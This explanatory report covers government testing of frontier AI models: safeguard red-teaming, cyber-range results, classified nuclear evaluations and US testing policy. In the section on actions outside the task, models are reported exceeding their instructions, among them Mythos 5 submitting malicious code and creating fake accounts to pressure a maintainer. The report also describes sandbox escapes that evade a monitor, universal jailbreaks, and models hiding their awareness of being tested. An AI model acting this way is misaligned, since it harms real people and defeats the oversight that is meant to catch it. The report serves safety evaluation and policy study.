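A 50 percent success rate is worse than it may sound, since an attacker who fails can usually try again. The case is also good evidence for outside testing in particular, because OpenAI already knew about the flaws but had misjudged them.

The UK institute worked with OpenAI between May and August 2025 to find ways to make GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent give dangerous biological help. OpenAI has credited it with reporting more than a dozen weaknesses. The institute had access to test models without guardrails, as well as the safeguard prototypes and monitors. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent that July and GPT-5 in August, so the work began before both launches and continued after at least the first.

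Anthropic gave both governments access to Claude at several stages of development and to the classifiers that screen its traffic. The testers found several ways to hijack the model through hidden instructions. They also found a universal jailbreak (a single method that defeats a model's refusals across many forbidden subjects) that evaded the standard detection tools. Anthropic decided that a patch would not be enough and restructured its whole safeguard system. This is the largest product change that any developer has publicly attributed to government testing.

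Most of this comes from the companies' own blog posts, so it may be incomplete. Anthropic concluded from the work that deeper access leads to more sophisticated discoveries. That is plausible, and the OpenAI cases fit it. But the testers with the deepest access also had months to work, so it's hard to tell how much the access helped and how much the extra time did.

### The hacking tests of 2026

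The UK institute measures models' hacking ability in two main ways. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must find a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In a cyber range, which is a simulated network, it must carry out many such steps in sequence, as a real intruder would.

In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had succeeded on 73 percent of its expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model had completed any of them before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

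The table gives the main range results. Its last column depends partly on what counts as a release, because Anthropic at first offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

| Model | Range | Completed runs | Tested before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Before any general release; unclear whether before the partner launch on April 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Unclear |
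| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | Before any general release, but reported a month after the partner launch |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | As above |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | Probably after |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 that finished | Unclear |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | Yes, November 10 to 13 |

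The April version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes the institute's report in May that a newer checkpoint was the first model to complete it. That checkpoint also doubled the earlier version's score on The Last Ones. The doubling is limited evidence of improvement, because if the two versions were equally good, ten runs each would still produce a gap that large in the newer one's favor about one time in eight. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives GPT-5.5's score as 3 of 10, and the difference between that and Mythos's 6 of 10 could also be due to chance.

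In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that forecast too, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

These early ranges were easy targets in some respects, because nobody was defending the networks and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI said so in April and declined to conclude that Mythos Preview could break into well-defended systems. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported the same caveat for OpenAI's model. But the scores may also understate what the models could do. AISI stopped each run after 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that point.

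The institute therefore spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but nobody deliberately put one in this range. The two Astra models still got in on every run that finished. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that they "blew through" the new tests the first time, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

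Zero Energy still differed from a real company because it had no active defenders. A setup error also gave the models more starting access than the institute intended. The institute has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the institute expects to test other developers' models in future.

Constantin reports that the UK institute had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra for these tests from November 10 to 13, about a week before the launch. So OpenAI was again giving Britain unreleased models within weeks of the reported American reversal in October. Four days was enough to run an existing test many times, but would not have been enough to design a new one in response to something surprising. By comparison, the institute's safeguard work with OpenAI in 2025 had taken about four months.

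### Actions outside the task

Some of the institute's most troubling findings were accidental. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that the institute ran 122 hacking evaluations on seven models between July 25 and 28, 2026, and that in ten of them a model did something its instructions didn't allow. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten, in 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other six models accounted for the remaining one, in 79 runs.

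In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. The institute no longer gives models open internet access by default in its hacking tests. This test took place after release, since Anthropic had launched Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers on June 9. But the cyber safeguards were off, so an ordinary Anthropic customer couldn't have reproduced the incident.

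OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went beyond its assigned task in about 12 percent of samples when the institute tested it for similar behavior. The share fell to 0.4 percent when the instructions explicitly prohibited internet access, Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. But a business using such a model may not think of every rule it needs, and the 12 percent figure is probably the better guide to how the model will behave when a rule is missing.

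One remedy is to have a second AI system monitor the first and stop it before it does harm. The institute tested how well such monitoring works with several models before their release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

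In one experiment the institute asked models to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. 凤凰网科技 notes that the 45 percent excludes runs in which the model refused to try, and that it refused in 64 percent of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about one in six runs there. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

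Reading a model's reasoning might help a monitor, but models increasingly don't need to write it down. Without any written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the tested models could only solve problems that would take about six minutes.

### When a model suspects a test

In 96 percent of runs in one UK test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网科技 reported. A model may behave better when it suspects a test, which makes its good behavior weaker evidence of how it will act in ordinary use. The figure doesn't show that suspicion changed what the model did, but the testers couldn't easily check by comparing runs with and without suspicion, because there were so few without it.

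Checking a model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test isn't reliable either. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time when the UK institute tested it, but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. Its predecessor identified fewer tests but disclosed this more often. Apollo Research (2026), which also evaluates models, warns that more capable models will probably hide their awareness better. Some models still mention testing openly, as when Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

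Anthropic has used tools that interpret the model's internal activity to look for suspicion that it is being tested. On that measure, awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of the company's audits of Mythos 5.2. The figure isn't comparable with the institute's 96 percent, which counts runs where the model merely considered that it might be in a test. It also doesn't show how far to discount the results because, as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

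Anthropic and the institute disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when they investigated the July incident, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training may explain the difference, or the newer models may have noticed the test. Access to the models' internal activity would help to settle the question, because it would give testers more evidence than the models' answers alone.

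Bad behavior in a test is harder to explain away. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that its reasons for thinking so were invalid. In replications of the test, the model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of a fault even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real. If anything, I'd go further and say that a model that talks itself into believing its victims are imaginary shouldn't be trusted around real people.

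A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less for the hacking results. It could lead the model to hide a skill by failing on purpose, but it wouldn't help the model break into a network. Cheating is a bigger concern because it can make a model look more capable than it is. AISI built a monitor to look for cheating in its cyber evaluations and treats the counts as minimum estimates. In one case, AISI had accidentally set an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

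### Repairs and release decisions

The clearest published changes that followed from government findings are repairs. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, and Anthropic rebuilt its safeguards. Testing improved these products, but neither company is known to have delayed or withdrawn a model because of what the testers found.

If testers find that a model is very good at hacking, the developer can't fix that like a bug, but it can add safeguards, restrict who gets the model or hold it back. Anthropic does the first two by offering one underlying model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for Mythos. When the company introduced this split in June, its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) justified it by the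 serious damage that Fable 5 could do without safeguards, a , view the company didn't need a government test to reach.

OpenAI also began with its own tests of Astra. In August 2026 it said that preliminary evaluations couldn't rule out its "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI responded by testing its safeguards more. The Zero Energy results later supported the Critical rating, but the institute published them on December 1, about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale.

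GPT-5.6 is the best example of a government changing a release. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed the full public launch at the US government's request, according to The News International's *OpenAI delays public launch of GPT-5.6 amid US government vetting* (2026). The strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, went first to about 20 partners approved by the government (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). Sam Altman reportedly told staff that the government was "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*).

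No public account ties the delay to a particular test result. It may have rested on classified findings, but a simpler explanation is that the government wanted time to set up a review and had not yet finished one. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Rollout To Trusted Partners Following US Government Request* reports that the limited preview was to last while officials worked out a framework for evaluating advanced AI. OpenAI complied with the government's request but opposed making such previews a permanent requirement.

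GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that the government is known to have held back, was weaker at hacking than GPT-6.2 Astra. Sol later failed every attempt at the Zero Energy range, while Astra completed it in all 12 of its runs and went on sale about a week afterwards with its safeguards on. Officials in June couldn't have known how Sol would do, because the institute hadn't finished the range, and they may have been worried about more than hacking.

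## How do classified evaluations with national laboratories work?

Testers can see whether a model has broken into a simulated network, but its advice on building a nuclear weapon is harder to check because the right answers for the hardest parts are state secrets. The US government therefore runs some tests on classified computer systems, with help from the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. The best-documented case is the National Nuclear Security Administration's (NNSA) work with Anthropic. NNSA is the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear weapons and tries to stop others from building them.

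### Why the questions and answers are secret

In 2024, OpenAI used only unclassified information to test whether its o1 model could help someone develop nuclear or radiological weapons. Based on those tests, the company believed that o1, with its safeguards on, could not meaningfully help. But it acknowledged that it couldn't assess certain steps in developing such weapons, and that a comprehensive evaluation would need the Energy Department's help.

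An engineer without a clearance can't write the missing part of the test, partly because good questions can disclose secrets. Asking about an obscure problem in weapon design reveals that the problem exists and that solving it matters. The engineer can't grade the answers either, because only someone who knows the real design could tell whether a detailed, confident answer is correct or contains an error that would set a weapons program back by years. A company can employ people with clearances, as OpenAI does, but they aren't allowed to share what they learn with uncleared colleagues who train the model.

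Nuclear weapons also have their own secrecy law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which puts information about their design into a category called restricted data. American officials have long read the act as covering such information even when a private person works it out independently, though the courts have never settled the point. On that reading, a model's correct answer could be restricted data as soon as it appears on the tester's screen, which is a good reason to run the tests in a secure room.

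### The steps of an evaluation

NNSA and Anthropic have described their tests only in outline, but President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) specifies what NNSA's testing facilities should be able to do. Together these accounts give a fair idea of the procedure.

The testers first put the model on a system approved for secrets. They can copy the weights onto government computers or connect to a copy that a cleared cloud provider hosts. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for a top secret environment, and believed this was the first use of a frontier model in one, according to Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Biden asked for technical and legal tools to make such transfers fast and secure. The legal tools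 matter because the weights are the company's most valuable property, and it will want to know who can copy them.

Biden wanted NNSA to have automated evaluations, which put the same questions to every new model so that the results can be compared. He also wanted an interface for red-teaming, in which experts play the attacker and improvise. An expert who gets a vague but promising reply can ask follow-up questions, which isn't possible with a fixed list. NNSA was to test models as supplied and, where appropriate, after modifications that might improve their performance, such as extra training on specialized material. A foreign government that stole the weights could make the same changes.

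Cleared specialists then judge the replies for accuracy and estimate how much time or expertise each one would save someone who already has the textbooks. They need this estimate because an accurate reply may contain only what any library has, such as an explanation of nuclear fission.

Finally, officials decide what they may tell the company. They can't send uncleared engineers a transcript full of restricted data, but they can send a general verdict or a list of warning signs. Biden made the US center the main channel for warning a developer that its model could significantly harm public safety and recommending what to do about it. He also gave NNSA 30 days from receiving a model to finish an initial evaluation. That is fast enough to fit a product launch, but a company could still leave too little time by sending the model late.

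### What NNSA and Anthropic built

NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot due to run until February 2025. Anthropic had released the first model in March 2024 and the second in June. At least part of this work therefore took place after release, so it shows that classified testing is feasible but not that it can be done before a launch.

Anthropic withheld the pilot's findings from the public because the testing was sensitive, but told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations. The public still doesn't know whether Claude gave the red-teamers anything useful to a bomb-maker.

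After a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level Anthropic's staff could read. The staff used it to build a classifier that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could share its real material with the other to test the classifier. Anthropic instead took example prompts from NNSA and generated artificial ones, more than 300 in all, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

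Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) pointed out that the classifier labeled the other 5.2 percent of harmful prompts benign, which is the dangerous kind of error.

These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful. If there were about 300, the classifier missed roughly 11 of 220 harmful prompts and correctly passed all of the roughly 80 harmless ones. That sample is so small that a classifier that wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless conversations would still make no errors on it about one time in eleven. Real traffic is overwhelmingly harmless, so even a much lower rate could make the few serious cases hard to find among the false alarms.

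The prompts were probably also easier to classify than real conversations. Anthropic described them as clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges, whereas someone seeking nuclear help from a chatbot will try to hide their intent. Anthropic also refined the classifier between rounds, so the final score may be too high if it reused some prompts.

Anthropic then tried the classifier on some of Claude's real traffic. It wrongly flagged some conversations about Middle East news involving nuclear weapons. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught members of Anthropic's red team, who were sending deliberately alarming prompts and didn't know it was running. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic gave no error rates for real traffic, and missed conversations are hard to count.

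Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, has called the project security theater. Khlaaf argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. This is a serious objection to the idea that Claude might recite a secret design, but a weaker one to the possibility that a capable model could work out something sensitive from public physics or help a user organize scattered public information. Biden's memorandum noted a related danger, that AI systems had extracted previously inaccessible insights from redacted data. The red-teaming results could help settle the disagreement, but they are classified.

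In early 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported that the order could affect the partnership's nuclear work. It's unclear whether the evaluations stopped. Anthropic was cooperating with US intelligence agencies again by June, so the order did not end all of its classified work with the government.

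### OpenAI's two projects at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory announced a biology study with OpenAI in July 2024. Researchers planned to have people carry out ordinary laboratory tasks with help from GPT-4o, including its voice and vision features, and measure how much more they completed and how accurately. The tasks might include inserting foreign genetic material into an organism, growing cells and separating them in a centrifuge. These tasks are harmless, but they stand in for more complex work that someone could misuse.

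A harmless substitute task lets evaluators test for danger without asking a dangerous question. It also tests practical skill, which written tests miss. A novice who can recite a procedure may still be unable to perform it, and may do much better by showing the equipment to a model through a camera. OpenAI (2024) planned to include voice systems that it had not yet released. The drawback is that someone must judge how closely the substitute task resembles the dangerous one, and that judgment may require secret knowledge. OpenAI later called the study a success but gave no results at the time.

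The second project was a January 2025 deal to use OpenAI's models. The company agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers there and at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. The planned uses included basic physics, protecting the power grid, and nuclear security. For nuclear security, OpenAI promised a selective review of each use and safety advice from its cleared researchers, according to its *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025). Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that by August, Venado had moved to a classified network and was running OpenAI's o3.

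The installation of o3 at Los Alamos, like NNSA's tests of Claude, involved secure computers, cleared staff and a frontier model, but its purpose was to speed up the laboratories' research. Their scientists may well have learned something about the model's dangers, though nobody had asked them to report on it.

### Testing for danger and adopting a tool

A danger test measures what a hostile stranger could do with a model, while a buyer wants to know whether the model is good at their own work. The same result can therefore raise concern about a model and make it more attractive to a buyer. For example, if a model reasons unusually well about nuclear physics, NNSA has reason to worry about the public version and to want a copy itself.

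Biden's memorandum separated evaluating AI models for risks from adopting them for government use. It let agencies run their own tests before buying a model, even before its public release, and gave the US center no part in judging whether a model was suitable for national security work. In practice, the same organizations evaluate and use the models. In July 2025, Anthropic announced that Livermore was extending Claude to its whole laboratory of about 10,000 people, for work that included nuclear deterrence. A month later, Anthropic and NNSA, which oversees Livermore, presented their classifier. The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) quotes Jill Hruby, then NNSA's administrator, as saying that the government had a responsibility to evaluate AI's potential impacts and to "harness AI for nuclear and national security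 missions".

There are good reasons for a laboratory to test a model it also uses. Few people understand both nuclear weapons and AI, and people who use a model every day will notice things that a visiting tester misses. But a laboratory that has built its work around a model also has something to lose if a test goes badly.

The word "test" can add to the confusion, because it can also refer to agencies using a model to test their own networks. Finley (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, reported for the Associated Press that intelligence agencies had used Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own secure networks. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An unnamed official said, more cautiously, that Mythos had found certain vulnerabilities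 in that time but had not necessarily been able to exploit them. The exercise still produced evidence about how dangerous Mythos could be in other hands, and this evidence may be better than a simulated network would provide, since the targets were real.

### The 2024 assignments and the TRAINS Taskforce

National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which Biden signed on October 24, 2024, divided the testing of frontier models among several agencies, roughly by subject and by how much classified knowledge each subject required. The Commerce Department's center led unclassified testing except on nuclear risk, where the Energy Department led both classified and unclassified testing.

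| Agency | Testing task in October 2024 | Nearest provision in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce, through the US center | Lead voluntary, unclassified tests of cyber, biological, chemical and autonomy risks | None |
| National Security Agency | Build fast classified tests of whether models could speed up cyberattacks | Help write standard methods for testing national security AI |
| Energy, through NNSA | Build classified and unclassified tests of nuclear and radiological risk | None specific to nuclear risk; partnerships with willing companies may include joint red-teaming |
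| Energy, Homeland Security and the US center | Plan future classified tests of chemical and biological risk | None |

Agencies had to send their results to the center within 30 days of finishing a test, subject to the rules on classified information. The center and the Energy Department each had to report to the president at least once a year. The memorandum required officials to be ready to test models, but companies could choose whether to provide them.

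A month later the center set up the TRAINS Taskforce, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security, to coordinate the work. The center chairs it. The other founding members were the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than 10 agencies were taking part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

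TRAINS develops new tests, assesses risks jointly and runs red-teaming exercises. Its work covers nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The center's test of o1 in late 2024 is an example of how agencies can divide such work. NIST reported that experts from the National Security Agency and Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency helped with the hacking evaluations, and that experts from the National Institutes of Health and Homeland Security helped with biology. This arrangement lets a small office borrow specialists it could not afford to employ.

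In return, the specialists' agencies also get findings they can use. Slides that NIST (2026) presented in March list three goals for TRAINS, including distributing findings to partners in the national security community "for use in their mission space". That wording could cover an agency's own operations as well as its defenses, and the public terms of the testing agreements do not rule out operational use either.

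### What survives of the 2024 memorandum

Trump left NSM-25 in place for more than a year after he revoked Biden's executive order on AI. On June 5, 2026, he rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance and replaced them with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), or Memorandum 11.

Memorandum 11 is mainly about giving AI to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly, and most of its testing provisions serve that purpose. It calls for standard methods of checking national security AI, and for a test range for national security uses if Congress provides the money. The partnerships with companies, which may include joint red-teaming, are meant to help protect American AI from threats such as distillation, in which a rival trains a model on another model's answers. Trump did not address the memorandum to the commerce secretary, and he left out the earlier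 instruction to test models for nuclear risk, the 30-day target and the annual reports to the president.

The practical effect may be smaller than this suggests. NNSA doesn't need a presidential memorandum to test a model that a company offers it, and the new document leaves agencies' legal powers unchanged. The center can still convene TRAINS, and its agreements with companies allow for classified testing. However, NIST's description of those agreements and its count of more than 10 agencies in TRAINS both date from the month before Trump rescinded NSM-25, so they don't cover what happened afterwards.

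Hacking tests also gained a new basis that June, when Trump signed an executive order directing the National Security Agency to help develop a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities. Nuclear and biological tests received no comparable public directive. Officials may have included instructions for them in Memorandum 11's classified annex, which was due by early September. If they didn't, these tests now depend on agencies choosing to continue them, a weaker basis than an order with deadlines.

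One provision of Memorandum 11 explicitly protects testing. The memorandum tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including the policy that no supplier should be able to switch off an AI system the military relies on. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons that include "test and evaluation arrangements". An agency could therefore stop buying a company's models and still examine them for danger.

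### What the secrecy covers

Classification protects what the government knows about weapons but doesn't give it any knowledge of Anthropic's research. NNSA's specialists may hold the country's highest clearances and still have no right to see how Anthropic trained Claude, what its next model can do or how its engineers use the models they have.

Testing a model in a secure room does not make the model itself classified. The company keeps its copy and can continue to sell it, retrain it or use it internally. However, the company may know less than the government about one aspect of the model. If NNSA found that Claude could solve a particular problem in weapon design, Anthropic's engineers might receive only a general warning and would have to fix the model without knowing exactly what it had answered correctly.

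Restricted data is the most likely exception, because the law might treat a sufficiently dangerous answer as secret even if a private company's model produced it. Biden seems to have had this in mind in 2024, when he told the Energy Department to say in its yearly assessment whether anyone needed to take corrective action, including steps to prevent the unauthorized disclosure of restricted data. Trump dropped the assessment in 2026, but the Atomic Energy Act still applies. If a publicly sold model could explain how to design a working nuclear bomb, the government might have a stronger legal claim over the model than any of the testing agreements provides.

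## What did the June 2026 executive order add?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, four weeks after the US center announced its three newest testing agreements. Most of the order concerns defending American computer networks against hackers who use AI. Section 3 creates a second way for the government to see a model before release and puts security agencies in charge of that process.

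An earlier draft asked companies for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Trump called off a May 21 signing event because he thought the text might weaken the American lead over China. He later signed a version with a 30-day limit, without a ceremony.

### Section 3, clause by clause

The executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave three departments until August 1 to build the system: the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the director of the National Security Agency) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA).

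Clause (a) orders a classified benchmarking process, meaning a secret set of standard tests, for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". A developer may therefore not know in advance whether its model will cross the threshold, and the public cannot comment on that threshold, as the law firm Ropes & Gray points out.

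The order is somewhat unclear about whether the director only sets the threshold or also decides which models meet it. The phrase "such a determination" follows an instruction to set the threshold, so on a strict reading the director does only that. The next clause lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a model meets the threshold, without naming an official. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as giving the director both roles. That is probably how the system works, since few other officials could run the tests.

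Clause (b) directs the departments to design a voluntary framework with developers. Its first part lets a company ask whether models "under development" are covered. This is the broadest phrase in section 3, because a company could ask about a model that is halfway through training or that it never plans to sell. But only the developer can start the inquiry, and the phrase gives officials no right to ask for anything.

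The second part lets developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The window ends when the first partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Suppose Merrow, the invented company from earlier sections, plans to give its Heron model to 20 security companies on October 1 and to everyone on November 15. The government could get access on September 1 at the earliest. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release, the earliest date would be October 16, after the partners already had the model. Because 30 days is a maximum, Merrow could also hand over Heron on September 29 and still be within the terms.

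The word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner. An allied body such as the UK institute would presumably have to wait with the rest, which fits the White House's September 2026 request that American agencies test new models first. But the order doesn't mention foreign governments, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists sharing with them among the matters the administration has left unsettled.

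Government access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Trump left the content of these requirements to the framework. The requirement on use could settle whether an agency may employ a model's hacking skill in its own operations. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company that wants a remedy if an official leaks its model would need a separate contract.

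Under the third part, developers and the government choose the trusted partners together. Elsewhere in the order, Trump tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate. So the "covered" label marks a model as both dangerous and something defenders should have early. The choice of partners also affects commercial competition, because whoever gets the strongest model first has a head start.

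Under clause (c), section 3 can't be read as authorizing a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The clause limits only section 3, so the government keeps its powers under other laws. In the same month, the administration used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market.

### What moved from the Commerce Department to security agencies

The NSA now leads in judging models' hacking ability. Biden's 2024 memorandum had divided the testing of hacking risks between the US center and the NSA. Trump rescinded that memorandum three days after signing the order.

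The order still gives the Commerce Department a small role. The three lead departments must consult it, through NIST, when they design the benchmark and the framework, but the NSA director does not have to consult it about the determination itself. Commerce could therefore help write the tests without having a formal say in what score makes a model covered.

The order doesn't mention the center's agreements with the five companies, and the center kept them. It also kept its duty to lead unclassified evaluations, and it can still test models for biological and chemical risks, which the order's benchmark leaves out. In June Gizmodo described the center as the government's main AI testing unit and noted that it shared information about models' capabilities with the public. But the center has since stopped publishing its evaluations, and the order doesn't require the NSA to publish any.

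The law firm Ropes & Gray calls the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body significant. A practical argument for the choice is that the NSA has hackers who can judge whether a model's attack would work against a real target. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put frontier AI oversight under civilian leadership, wants the work done in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

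### The August framework

On August 3 a White House official said the framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through the framework with company staff at the White House. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended, according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Another Fortune article, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), adds Google to the list.

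It isn't clear what the companies agreed to. Nolan wrote that those at the meeting accepted the proposed arrangement. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House had announced no agreements, and Forlini wasn't sure the text was final. These accounts are compatible if the companies said they were willing to take part but signed nothing. No company has published a commitment to submit a particular model under the framework.

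Officials didn't let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies have largely been working from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of September 9. Outsiders know about it from people who were briefed. The table compares their accounts, mostly from Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4, with the text of the order.

| Question | Executive order | Framework, as people briefed on it described it |
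|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Those above a classified threshold of cyber capability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
| Open-weight models? | No exemption | Excluded |
| At what stage? | "Under development" | As close to public release as possible |
| Who is in charge? | The NSA director makes the determination | Various officials, with no single office running the review |
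| What protects the model? | "Appropriate" requirements | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |

The framework seems vaguer than the order about which models count. Neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" has a clear definition, and one person told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies "you know what I mean". Perhaps the classified benchmark sets the precise threshold and officials only summarized it at the meeting. If so, the companies that most need to know the threshold still can't plan around it.

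The framework also appears narrower on timing. Officials encouraged companies to send models nearly ready for release, even though the order lets them ask about models in development. Results from testing a nearly finished model will apply to the product people use, but the developer has less time to change anything. A company that follows the advice also has no obvious moment to submit a model it doesn't plan to release.

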